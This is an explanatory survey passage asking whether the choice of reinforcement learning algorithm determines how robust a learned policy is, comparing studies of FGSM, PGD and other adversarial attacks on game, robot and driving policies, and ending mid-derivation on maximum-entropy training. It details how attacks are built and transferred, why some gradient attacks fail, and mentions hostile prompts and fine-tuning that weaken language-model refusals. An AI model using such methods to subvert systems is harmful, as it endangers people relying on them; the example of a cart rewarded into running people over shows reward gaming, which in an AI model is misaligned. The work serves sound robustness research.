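# Does the training algorithm determine how robust a learned policy is?

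## Policies, training algorithms and the meaning of robustness

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for the result, called a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the system so that it gets high rewards more often. This produces a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the system observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. Engineers have trained policies to play video games, steer simulated robots and, more recently, govern how a language model answers.

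Such policies can fail under very small disturbances. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) altered the screen images that game-playing policies received, sometimes by less than a person could notice, and scores fell sharply. They also conjectured that "particular learning algorithms may result in policies more resistant to adversarial attacks". In ordinary supervised learning the examples exist before training starts, but in reinforcement learning the policy's own actions determine which situations come up, so the algorithm, and even the random starting weights, affect what the network learns from. Two policies trained for the same game might therefore rely on quite different features of the screen. The paper's comparison of three algorithms gave the conjecture some support.

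The conjecture is plausible, but "algorithm" and "resistant" can each mean several things, and the evidence is hard to interpret without distinguishing those meanings.

A warehouse cart at a junction has a load to deliver to a dock. It can reach the dock in one step through a short aisle or in three steps through a long one, and it earns 10 points when it arrives. Half the time, somebody is standing in the short aisle. A sensor reads 0.1 when that aisle is empty and 0.9 when it is occupied, and the cart's policy is to take the short aisle if the reading is below 0.5 and the long aisle otherwise.

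The return is the total reward of a run, usually with a discount factor, gamma, that shrinks rewards more the later they come. With gamma at 0.9, the short aisle returns 10 points and the long one 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. The value function V gives the expected return from a given situation under the policy, which is 10 when the short aisle is empty, 8.1 when it is occupied, and 9.05 on average. The Q-value is the expected return of taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards. When a person is in the short aisle, the Q-value is 8.1 for the long aisle but still 10 for the short one, because the reward counts only deliveries. An action's advantage is Q minus V, so driving at the person has an advantage of 1.9 points. Many algorithms raise the probability of actions with a positive advantage. Trained on this reward alone, the cart would learn to run people over, so something else must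 make it take the detour, such as a separate safety cost with a limit on it.

A language model fits the same scheme. The situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is often a single score for the finished answer.

### Four parts of a training algorithm

An algorithm's objective is the quantity that training pushes up. For most control algorithms this is expected return. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, added a bonus for randomness:

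$$J(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\right]$$

The entropy H is large when the policy spreads its probability over many actions, and the coefficient alpha sets the weight of entropy relative to reward. Setting alpha to zero gives the ordinary objective. Training with the entropy term is called maximum-entropy training, and theorists have proved some robustness guarantees for it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of a language model has a simpler objective: it raises the probability of given example answers and needs no reward.

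A deterministic policy always takes the same action on the same input, while a stochastic policy samples its action. A policy can be stochastic during training and deterministic in use. For example, Haarnoja and colleagues trained stochastic policies but evaluated them using the mean action, because that often scored better.

Training algorithms also differ in where their data comes from. On-policy algorithms learn from data the current policy has just generated, while off-policy algorithms learn from data from older policies, other models or people. Off-policy algorithms often keep this data in a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they sample at random.

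The last part is the regularizer, a penalty or limit that restrains training. Many regularizers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) caps the average KL divergence between the policy before an update and the policy after it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) replaced the cap with clipping. Once an update has raised a good action's probability by, say, 20 percent, raising it further does not increase the objective. Clipping removes the incentive for larger changes but does not bound them, which is why *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes it as neither a hard trust region nor a safety guarantee.

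Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. It uses what *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) calls a simple cross-entropy loss. The loss compares the trained model with a frozen reference model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that this implicitly imposes a KL constraint. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for language models, samples a group of answers to one prompt (64 in that work) and scores each. It then subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and makes answers that scored above the average more probable.

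| Algorithm | Objective | Policy type | Source of data | Regularizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (deep Q-network) | accurate Q-values; the policy takes the action with the highest | deterministic | off-policy, replay buffer | none |
| DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) | learned Q-value of the policy's action | deterministic | off-policy, replay buffer | none |
| TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) | as DDPG, with the lower of two Q-estimates as the learning target | deterministic | off-policy, replay buffer | smoothing of Q-values across similar actions |
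| SAC (soft actor-critic) | return plus alpha times entropy | stochastic in training, often deterministic in use | off-policy, replay buffer | the entropy term itself |
| TRPO | expected advantage | stochastic | on-policy | cap on KL divergence per update |
| PPO (proximal policy optimization) | expected advantage | stochastic | on-policy | clipping; optional entropy bonus |
| SFT | probability of the example answers | stochastic | off-policy: people or other models | none by default |
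| DPO | preference for the better answer over the worse | stochastic | usually off-policy: a fixed set of pairs | implicit KL constraint to a reference model |
| GRPO | reward relative to other answers to the same prompt | stochastic | on-policy | clipping; KL penalty to a reference model |

The KL terms in the last column compare two policies on the same input. A smoothness regularizer compares one policy's actions on two slightly different inputs and penalizes large changes, which are much closer to what an attacker exploits. None of the nine algorithms has one by default. The smoothing in TD3, which Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) introduced in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, evens out value estimates across similar actions, not across similar observations. But a smoothness regularizer is easy to add. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) added one to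 PPO, DDPG and DQN in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*.

Switching from one named algorithm to another therefore changes several parts at once. DQN and TRPO, two of the three algorithms whose policies Huang and colleagues attacked, differ in all four columns. If a DQN policy is less robust, the cause could be its deterministic choice of action, its replay buffer, its objective, its lack of a KL cap or some combination of these. SFT and GRPO differ in every column except policy type.

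Two algorithms that look similar on paper may differ more in practice. TRPO and PPO differ mainly in the regularizer, yet Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, traced most of PPO's advantage in reward to code details outside the core algorithm. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2020) reports that TRPO outperformed PPO when the same details were added to both. PPO's entropy bonus is also optional, and Schulman and colleagues left it out of their own control experiments, so "PPO" can refer to an objective with or without the bonus.

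*DeepSeekMath* used a cleaner design, comparing two versions of a method that samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains on them. The only difference was that one version sampled from the model as it was before this training, and the other from the model as it changed. The second became more accurate than the first late in training, when the two sources of data had diverged. The comparison measured accuracy in mathematics, not resistance to attacks, but a claim that on-policy data makes a policy robust would need a similarly controlled experiment.

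### Five kinds of disturbance

Robustness is how little a policy's behavior worsens under a disturbance of a stated kind and size. The term means little unless the kind is stated, because a cart that copes with a faulty sensor may fail on a wet floor.

Altering an observation changes the policy's input but not the world. If the cart's sensor reading is altered to 0.4, the aisle is still occupied, but the cart acts on the reading. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that such a change has an effect only if it alters the policy's decision at that step.

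When the actions or dynamics are altered, the readings are accurate, but the wheels slip or the load is heavier than any in training. Even one such change affects how the cart moves, so it affects the rest of the run whatever the policy decides.

A wrong reward does its damage during training. Schott and colleagues leave it out of their account of robustness because a finished policy no longer uses the reward. It belongs here because the choice of algorithm may affect how far a policy exploits a faulty reward. Faulty rewards are common. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20 percent of the labels in PRM800K, a carefully annotated dataset of mathematical reasoning, are incorrect, and that all the training methods it compares treat the reward signal as fully reliable.

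A hostile prompt is text that an attacker writes to get a language model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Formally, this is a change of input, but the attacker can write several pages from scratch, and the result need not be close to any harmless original.

Further training changes the weights, so if the cart's owner retrains it for a new warehouse, it may no longer detour around people. In language models, the concern is that benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data for an ordinary task, may still weaken a model's refusals.

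A proof that small changes in the input barely change the action shows that a policy is robust to altered observations of that size. It does not show that the policy is robust to any of the other four.

### The gap between nominal and worst-case return

For altered observations there is a standard measure. Let an adversary h replace each true state s with a false one, h(s), under an attack budget epsilon: at every step, no entry of the observation may move by more than epsilon. (Papers on PPO use the same letter for the clipping range, an unrelated number.) The nominal return J(π) is what the policy earns undisturbed. The worst-case return is what it earns under h\*, the adversary that does the most damage to return within the budget. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, write the gap as

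$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}),\qquad \pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(\cdot\mid s)=\pi(\cdot\mid h^*(s)),\qquad \|h^*(s)-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

The cart earns 9.05 on average. With a budget under 0.4, the adversary cannot push a reading of 0.1 past the threshold of 0.5, and the gap is zero. With a budget a little over 0.4, it can make an empty aisle look occupied every time. The cart then always takes the long way and earns 8.1, so the gap is 0.95. A robustness figure therefore means little without its budget, because a policy may look safe at every budget below the one at which it fails.

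A small gap also doesn't make a policy good, so one needs to know both returns, not just the difference. A cart that ignores its sensor and always takes the long aisle has a gap of zero, but its nominal return is lower and its worst case is the same. By contrast, in a three-state example from Zhang and colleagues, the policy that is best when undisturbed earns nothing under the adversary, while a policy that acts at random is unaffected and still earns something.

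In practice, nobody knows the optimal adversary for a large network, so researchers run the attacks they have and report the lowest return. The true worst-case return can be lower than this but not higher. The result depends greatly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the policy's internal weights, while a black-box attack works without them, for instance by building the disturbance against a separately trained policy and then applying it to the target policy.

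### Lost reward and unsafe behavior

The worst-case adversary in the cart example sends the cart on needless detours but harms no one. An adversary with the opposite aim makes an occupied aisle look empty by pushing a reading of 0.9 below the threshold. The return then rises from 9.05 to 10, even though the cart drives into a person in half of all runs. Researchers who recorded only reward would count this attack as a failure.

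The same thing happens in simulation. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained a car that earned reward for speed and incurred a safety cost for crossing a boundary or breaking a speed limit. With accurate observations, it averaged a reward of 561 and a cost of 0.16. They then gave it the false observations predicted to yield the most reward, within a perturbation limit of 0.05. Reward rose to 625 and cost to 184.

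Liu and colleagues define a task as tempting if some policy earns more reward than the best safe policy. Any such policy must break the safety limit, because no safe policy can earn more than the best one. An attacker who raises a policy's reward above the best safe policy's reward has therefore made the policy unsafe.

An attack can lower a policy's reward without making it much less safe. The maximal action difference attack, devised by Zhang and colleagues and used as a baseline in later studies, picks the false observation that changes the action most. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this attack takes neither reward nor safety cost into account. Against the policies of Liu and colleagues, it cut reward well but failed to raise cost effectively, possibly because a robot that performs badly stays out of risky regions.

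Reward is still useful as evidence. On another of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a car driving in a circle, the reward-seeking attack lowered reward from 447 to 296 while cost rose from 1.3 to 89, so someone who saw only the reward figures would still have known that something was wrong. Lost reward is a fair measure of harm when failure and harm coincide, as with a walking robot that stops earning reward when it falls, but a poor one when the dangerous route is also the quick one or when the reward doesn't account for the harm.

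Direct measures of safety can also mislead. Total cost grows with the length of a run, so an attack that ends the run early can lower the total while doing more damage, as *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) warns.

For language models, the two measures can easily give different results. A model that begins to refuse every request loses reward without endangering anyone, and a model may score very well for helpfulness by giving a clear and complete answer to a dangerous request. The more direct measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the unwanted behavior. Most control studies report lost reward instead, so their findings bear on safety only to the extent that those tasks rewarded safe behavior.

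## Standard reinforcement learning algorithms compared under attack

In at least five studies published since 2017, researchers trained policies for the same task with different algorithms, attacked them all in the same way and compared how much performance each policy lost. DQN did worst in the first two. The later results are harder to reconcile, and in two of the studies the ranking of the algorithms changed under a different attack.

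### DQN against on-policy algorithms

Huang and colleagues compared DQN and TRPO with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), an on-policy algorithm that trains a stochastic policy. They used four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and gave all three algorithms the same neural network, so differences in architecture cannot explain their results. The network received the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. For each game and algorithm, they trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Some combinations, such as A3C on Seaquest, produced only one policy good enough to include.

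Their attack was the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker takes the action that the policy favors, works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would make the policy less sure of that action, and moves every pixel by epsilon in the harmful direction:

$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here x is the screen, θ the network's weights, y the action the policy favors, and J a loss that grows as the policy gives y less probability. A small change to one pixel barely affects the loss, but FGSM changes all 28,224 input values, each in the direction that increases the loss, so the small effects add up.

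With epsilon at 0.001, the attack cut the score by half or more in many cases. Saving the altered screen as an ordinary image file would erase a change this small, because such files store brightness in steps of about 0.004. Policies from all three algorithms were vulnerable, but the DQN policies lost more, especially in Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders.

Altering the screen tests both how easily an attacker can fool the network and how well the policy recovers from a wrong move. Behzadan and Hsu (2019) tested only recovery in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*. They assumed an attacker that could choose when to force the worst available action, and they limited how often it could do so. The task was CartPole, in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole and earns a point per step, up to 500. Since there are only two actions, forcing the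 worst one usually means reversing the policy's push. The attacker was a separate DQN agent that learned when to intervene.

With five interventions, this adversary lowered the DQN policy's score by 462.5 points, the PPO policy's by 268.2, and that of a policy trained with A2C (the synchronous version of A3C) by 224. Without the tight limit, all three lost about 490 points, after an average of 6.95 interventions for DQN, 7.72 for PPO and 8.71 for A2C. These losses were nearly equal because the policies barely got to act. A policy that loses 491 of 500 points has dropped the pole within nine steps, and the adversary chose the action in about seven of them. With only five interventions, the policies had a chance to recover, but the DQN policy mostly failed to.

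Behzadan and Hsu set the entropy coefficient to zero for PPO and A2C, so an entropy bonus cannot explain why both did better than DQN. Training length might explain it, since the DQN policy trained for 100,000 steps, the A2C policy for 500,000 and the PPO policy for a million. Behzadan and Hsu also tested only one policy per algorithm. The adversary may have learned a poor attack against A2C, since its training is not guaranteed to find the best one, as they acknowledge. Still, DQN came last in two quite different tests, which is some evidence of a real weakness. It remains unclear which of DQN's several differences from PPO and A2C is responsible.

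### Five algorithms on simulated robots

DQN chooses from a short list of actions, so it does not suit a robot whose motors accept any value in a range. For such tasks, *A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared PPO, TRPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. The study used five simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator (Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Walker and Hopper). It ran six random seeds with 100 episodes each and recorded the percentage change in reward.

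The black-box attacks add noise to the observations or motor commands without using any information about the policy. The noise can have the same sign as each reading or command, the opposite sign, or a random one. Its size can be a percentage of the original value, so opposing noise of 50 percent halves a reading. Opposing noise did the most damage and same-sign noise the least. Observation noise did much of its harm early. On HalfCheetah, the largest drop came within the first 10 percent of budget, and the damage then leveled off. Action noise did steadily more damage as it grew.

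Under this noise, SAC and TD3 held up best at every budget, and DDPG was the most sensitive. But much of DDPG's poor result came from one robot, the four-legged Ant. Without Ant, TRPO held up worst. Pushing Ant's motors against the policy's commands also raised the reward for most algorithms, which suggests that the policies had not learned the task very well.

The white-box attacks produced different results. Liu, Lee and Sarkar attacked observations with FGSM and with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps (25 here) and keeps the result within the budget. These attacks affected most algorithms about equally, though DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive. For actions, the researchers used the myopic action space attack, which uses gradients to find the change in motor commands that should do the most immediate harm. The effect was again similar for most algorithms,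 but SAC's reward dropped sharply even at a small budget. Removing Ant did not change this pattern.

The two algorithms that coped best with noise each had a weakness that a better-informed attacker could find. Random changes to many readings partly cancel out, while a gradient attack chooses changes whose effects add up. A good score against noise is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a targeted attack.

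Despite these results, the study's summary ranks TD3 as the most robust algorithm overall. Averaging may explain this, because the white-box score pools all three attacks. At small budgets, the attack on actions seems to have raised TD3's average reward by almost 100 percent, but this effect disappeared when the Ant robot was excluded. A chance gain on one robot can therefore offset losses elsewhere.

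Liu, Lee and Sarkar suggest that SAC and TD3 resist noise because both learn two Q-values to avoid overestimation and both introduce randomness in training, SAC through its entropy bonus and TD3 through noise added to its target actions. They did not test this explanation. SAC's steep loss under the white-box attack on actions suggests that practice with random actions does not protect it in general. It may have learned to tolerate random errors in its actions but not the worst ones.

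### Counting collisions

Lost reward is only an indirect measure of whether an attack makes a policy dangerous. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted safety violations instead. In their main task, a small wheeled robot has to reach a target without a map, using 15 laser distance readings and the target's relative position. They trained the robot with PPO and repeated the analysis with TD3.

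The researchers used formal verification to search the robot's whole range of inputs, rather than attacking it step by step. The software passes an interval of inputs through the network and computes bounds on the possible outputs. If the bounds show that the policy always obeys a safety rule, such as not moving toward an obstacle the robot's sensors have detected, the software marks that region as safe. If they show that it always breaks the rule, the software marks the region as unsafe. If the bounds are too loose to tell either way, the software splits the region and checks each part. The adversarial rate is the percentage of the input range in which the policy breaks a rule. The researchers then started the robot near unsafe inputs and counted collisions.

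| | PPO (5 agents) | TD3 (4 agents) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary collision rate | 1 to 2% | 1 to 2% |
| Adversarial rate | 0.8 to 2.8% | 1.0 to 6.5% |
| Collision rate near unsafe inputs | 17 to 23% | 12 to 34% |

Corsi and colleagues conclude that adversarial inputs do not depend on the training algorithm. Their data support the weaker claim that neither PPO nor TD3 prevents them. Every agent had unsafe regions, and collisions near those regions were many times more common than usual. But the average adversarial rate was 1.8 percent for PPO and 3.5 percent for TD3. With so few agents and such a wide spread, that difference could be real or due to chance.

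Other choices mattered at least as much as the algorithm. The average adversarial rate rose from 1.69 to 4.59 percent when the navigation network grew from two layers of 32 neurons to six layers of 256, although the comparison included only agents that performed well. This increase is larger than the difference between PPO and TD3. Someone comparing a large SAC network with a small PPO network could easily attribute an effect of network size to the algorithm.

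The study also shows that ordinary testing can miss unsafe inputs. In a simpler grid task, each agent made roughly 120,000 moves without a collision, yet verification found such inputs for all of them.

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of methods for robust reinforcement learning, also measured safety. In one task, a robot arm had to open a drawer under frictions, masses and delays outside its training range, while keeping a running safety cost for straining its joints below a limit. The benchmark compared five methods on this task, all using PPO as the base algorithm. Domain randomization varied the simulator's physics during training, and SPiDR did the same but also penalized actions whose safety was uncertain. Both opened the drawer in 99.6 percent of episodes, but 84 percent of episodes stayed within the cost limit with SPiDR and none did with domain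 randomization alone.

Under changed conditions, not deliberate attacks, two robots trained with PPO did the job equally well but had very different safety records. The obvious reason is that only one training procedure took the safety cost into account. The robots shared a base algorithm but were trained on different objectives, so a buyer could not have judged their safety from knowing only that they were trained with PPO.

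### A ranking that flips with the attack

Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) show the instability most clearly in *RoAd-RL*, one of the most recent comparisons. They attacked DQN, PPO and SAC agents on LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land safely using eight readings, and on a simulated highway with 25 readings. They used FGSM, a ten-step PGD attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which at each iteration changes only the two readings that most affect the policy.

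They ran every attack at five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and measured the share of the undisturbed score that survived:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{\int_0^{0.05}J_{\text{attacked}}(\epsilon)\,d\epsilon}{\int_0^{0.05}J_{\text{clean}}\,d\epsilon}$$

A value of 1 means no loss. The figure averages over small and large budgets, so a policy that collapses only at the largest budget can still score fairly well. On LunarLander, without any added defense, the results were:

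| Algorithm | Best average return in training | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 273.4 | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| SAC | 286.0 | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| PPO | 122.5 | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |

SAC was more robust than DQN under FGSM but less robust under PGD, so the choice between them depends on which attack is tested. Mohan and colleagues attribute SAC's weaker result under PGD to its smooth, continuous policy, which gives an iterative attack useful gradients.

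On the highway, the same attacks had almost no effect. The lowest share kept was 0.969, for DQN under FGSM, and SAC's figures were all slightly above 1. PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every added defense, including filters that distorted the observations enough to ruin SAC's driving. A policy that does the same thing whatever it observes would produce these scores. If PPO learned such a policy, its perfect score is not evidence in its favor.

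### Why the rankings reverse

A weak attack makes a policy look robust, and an attack's strength varies from policy to policy. PGD is usually stronger than the related FGSM attack, but DQN on LunarLander lost more points under FGSM. Step size may be the reason. By default, RoAd-RL's PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget, so it reaches the edge of the budget only if every step goes in the same direction, whereas FGSM gets there in one step. Both attacks also target the policy's current decision without considering the rest of the run, so the attack that disturbs the decision more does not necessarily lower the score more.

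The same method can also produce a different attack for each algorithm. Liu, Lee and Sarkar took their gradients from each algorithm's own actor loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce when it updates the policy. In TD3 and DDPG, this loss is the negative of a learned Q-value, so an attacker who increases it is searching for observations with a low expected return. PPO's loss compares the probabilities of actions before and after an update and is not designed to identify harmful observations, which may explain some of PPO's apparent robustness. More elaborate attacks train a network to produce the false observations, but they are sensitive to their settings, and Andam and colleagues note that some earlier evaluations tried as few as 30 settings.

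Gradient attacks have a further problem with very confident policies. Suppose that a policy computes a score z for each action and converts the scores into probabilities p with the softmax function. The gradient of the FGSM loss with respect to the scores is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_a}=p_a-\mathbb{1}[a=a^*]$$

where a\* is the favored action and the last term is 1 for that action and 0 for the others. As the policy becomes certain, p approaches 1 for the favored action and 0 for the rest, and the gradient shrinks toward zero. FGSM uses only the sign, so a small gradient is no obstacle. But once the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, the attacker has no direction to follow and leaves the observation unchanged. The policy then passes the test without facing an attack.

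A tiny change in the input usually leaves DQN's highest-valued action the same, so the gradient of the policy's choice is zero for almost all inputs. To attack it, Huang and colleagues had to treat the policy as stochastic. They applied a softmax to the Q-values, computed the perturbation from the resulting probabilities, and then ran the real, deterministic policy on the altered screen.

How well this stand-in works depends on the units of reward. The warehouse cart has Q-values of 10 for the short aisle and 8.1 for the long one. The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, which an attacker can use. If the cart's owner awarded 1,000 points per delivery instead of 10, the Q-values would be 1,000 and 810. The cart would make the same decisions, but the first probability would round to 1 and the attack would fail.

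This flaw can only make DQN look more robust than it is, so it does not undermine the finding of Huang and colleagues that DQN was the most vulnerable. If the TRPO and A3C policies were overconfident, however, their apparent advantage would come partly from failed attacks, which could undermine the finding.

Differences in skill distort the comparison in another way. RoAd-RL's PPO agent scored above 1.0 on LunarLander because it was bad at landing, and small disturbances happened to help. Dividing by the clean score exaggerates such gains for weak agents. Nine extra points give an agent that averages 20 when undisturbed a ratio of 1.45, but raise the ratio to only about 1.03 for an agent that averages 280. Mohan and colleagues themselves warn against reading PPO's figures as robustness.

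Comparing raw scores instead of shares does not solve the problem. In RobustRLlib, off-policy methods generally scored higher on simulated walking and running robots under altered physics, and on-policy methods scored higher in a maze and a car-racing game. Each group may be more robust on certain tasks, or just better at them. Chen and colleagues favor an explanation based on learning, in which frequent rewards in locomotion let off-policy methods reuse old experience, while finding a way through a maze may depend more on recent attempts. They also trained PPO for two million steps and SAC for one million, which compensated for PPO's slower learning, but the networks they used for locomotion still differed, with layers of 256 neurons for SAC and 64 for PPO.

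Mohan and colleagues ran DQN and SAC on different versions of LunarLander, because DQN needs discrete actions and standard SAC needs continuous ones. This makes their results harder to compare. The attack budget was also measured differently. Against DQN, the attacker could change each of the eight readings by up to epsilon, while against SAC, epsilon limited the length of the whole change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). At a budget of 0.05, the attacker could therefore make a change of length 0.05 × √8, or about 0.14, against DQN, but only 0.05 against SAC. This weaker attack may partly explain SAC's good result under FGSM, and it makes SAC's poor result under PGD more worrying.

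Finally, most of these comparisons rest on very few trained agents. Mohan and colleagues trained one agent per algorithm for each task and used three random seeds to vary the test episodes. Corsi and colleagues trained enough navigation agents to form 20 pairs of one PPO agent and one TD3 agent. PPO has the lower adversarial rate in 14 of those pairs, TD3 in five, and one is a tie. A researcher who had trained only one agent with each algorithm would therefore have had a one in four chance of reporting the opposite order from the averages. The results can also depend on when training stops. In the grid task, the unsafe regions of a single policy moved between snapshots only 20 updates apart.

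### Attacks that carry over between algorithms and games

Policies trained with different algorithms appear to share some weaknesses, since perturbations designed for one often work against another. Huang and colleagues computed perturbations on one policy and applied them to others, including across algorithms such as DQN and TRPO. The perturbations worked best on the policy they were made for, less well on another policy trained with the same algorithm, and least well on a policy trained with a different algorithm. But in most games, even perturbations transferred between algorithms cut scores significantly, especially when larger perturbations were allowed. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning (2025)*, a survey, describes a similar result by Fan and colleagues, in which attacks built for DQN remained effective against A2C and PPO policies in a strategy game.

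The drop in damage from the second case to the third roughly measures how much of the weakness is specific to the algorithm. The damage does drop, so the algorithm matters, but the damage that remains must come from something the policies share.

When Huang and colleagues let the attacker concentrate its whole budget on a few pixels instead of spreading it evenly, perturbations made for a different algorithm were, in most cases, almost as harmful as ones made for the target. Their Pong example suggests why. The best use of a few pixels was to draw a fake ball below the real one, and any policy that has learned to follow the ball may follow the fake one, however it was trained. In such cases the shared vulnerability comes from the task itself, so switching to another standard algorithm will not remove it.

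Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that a perturbation computed in one game can harm a policy even in a different game. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a task with states, actions and rewards, and here each Atari game is one. Korkmaz took a single random screen from one game and found the direction of change that most easily alters the policy's action, then added that same pattern to every screen of a different game played by a different policy. Damage was scaled so that 0 means the score without an attack and 1 means the score from always choosing the worst action.

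| Game under attack | Pattern taken from another game | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|
| CrazyClimber | 0.993 | 0.054 |
| Pong | 0.946 | 0.045 |
| JamesBond | 0.910 | 0.038 |
| RoadRunner | 0.816 | 0.027 |
| BankHeist | 0.496 | 0.078 |
| TimePilot | 0.312 | 0.031 |

In half of the games, a pattern from elsewhere did at least as much harm as one from the game itself. The patterns often worked by pushing the policy toward the same action on screen after screen. In JamesBond, for example, the favored action kept the player from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

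The effect depends on how the attacker computes the pattern. The figures above come from a method that favors changing few pixels. With a second, widely used method, patterns from other games caused almost no damage (below 0.04) in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot.

Korkmaz also applied patterns from ordinary policies to policies that had trained with a defense against perturbed observations. Within the same game, the damage was 0.397 in RoadRunner, 0.758 in BankHeist and 1.0 in Pong. Korkmaz concludes that the weaknesses come from the training environments, which contain features that are useful for playing but easy to disturb, and that policies learn these features whatever the algorithm. This conclusion goes further than the experiment, because all the agents, including the defended ones, were variants of DQN, a narrow family of algorithms. They also had similar networks that read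 similar images, so the weaknesses could come from the architecture just as well as from the games. The cross-algorithm experiment of Huang and colleagues has the same gap, because it used a shared network by design. Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies algorithm and architecture independently.

Corsi and colleagues, however, found that weaknesses did not carry over even between PPO navigation agents that differed only in their random starting weights. They took the unsafe inputs of one agent and started four other agents near those inputs. The four collided in only 1 to 3 percent of runs, about their normal rate, compared with 17 to 21 percent when they started near their own unsafe inputs.

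The two findings are compatible because two policies may be sensitive to the same kind of change and still make mistakes on different inputs. Huang and colleagues and Korkmaz transferred a pattern of change added to thousands of pixels on every screen, while Corsi and colleagues transferred particular combinations of 17 readings at which one policy goes wrong. The first finding helps an attacker with access to images, who may be able to prepare an attack using a substitute policy trained with any convenient algorithm. The second means that a safety engineer who finds no faults in one trained policy cannot assume the next one is sound, even if it comes from identical code.

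### Rankings by study

The table gives the order in each comparison, and the number of trained agents behind it for each algorithm and task.

| Study | Task | Disturbance | Most to least robust | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | four Atari games | white-box, on screens | TRPO and A3C, then DQN | 1 to 3 |
| Behzadan and Hsu | CartPole | five forced actions | A2C, PPO, DQN | 1 |
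| Liu, Lee and Sarkar | five MuJoCo robots | added noise | SAC and TD3, then PPO, then TRPO and DDPG | 6 |
| Liu, Lee and Sarkar | five MuJoCo robots | white-box, on observations | most alike; DDPG and TD3 last | 6 |
| Liu, Lee and Sarkar | five MuJoCo robots | white-box, on actions | most alike; SAC last | 6 |
| Corsi and colleagues | robot navigation | starts near unsafe inputs | PPO and TD3 overlap | 5 and 4 |
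| Mohan and colleagues | LunarLander | FGSM | SAC, DQN (PPO too weak to rank) | 1 |
| Mohan and colleagues | LunarLander | PGD or JSMA | DQN, SAC (PPO too weak to rank) | 1 |
| Mohan and colleagues | highway driving | FGSM, PGD or JSMA | no clear order; almost no losses | 1 |
| Chen and colleagues | simulated locomotion | mostly altered physics | off-policy methods score higher | 5 |
| Chen and colleagues | maze, car racing | altered physics, some attacks on actions | on-policy methods score higher | 5 |

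## Maximum-entropy training

SAC performed well under random noise in a comparison by Liu, Lee and Sarkar, who attributed this partly to its entropy bonus. Earlier work had proved that such a bonus protects a policy against certain errors in the reward and certain changes in dynamics. The proofs do not cover altered observations, which most of the attacks on control policies described so far rely on.

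### An imagined adversary that changes the rewards

Maximum-entropy training adds an entropy bonus, weighted by alpha, so the policy gives up some reward to keep some probability on several actions. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to a game. The policy commits to its action probabilities, and an imagined adversary then changes the rewards, within a budget, to hurt that policy as much as possible. The maximum-entropy policy does best in this game.

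The derivation is short for a single decision. Let π₀ be a reference policy that picks each of n actions with equal probability. The KL divergence from π₀ to the policy is then log n minus the policy's entropy, so a bonus of alpha times entropy and a penalty of alpha times KL differ only by the constant α log n, and both lead to the same best policy. Now let the adversary subtract an amount Δ(a) from the reward of each action (a negative Δ raises the reward), subject to

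$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\Delta(a)/\alpha}\le 1$$

Write q(a) for the term π₀(a)e^{Δ(a)/α}. The budget then requires that q sum to at most 1, and the reward that the policy loses on average is

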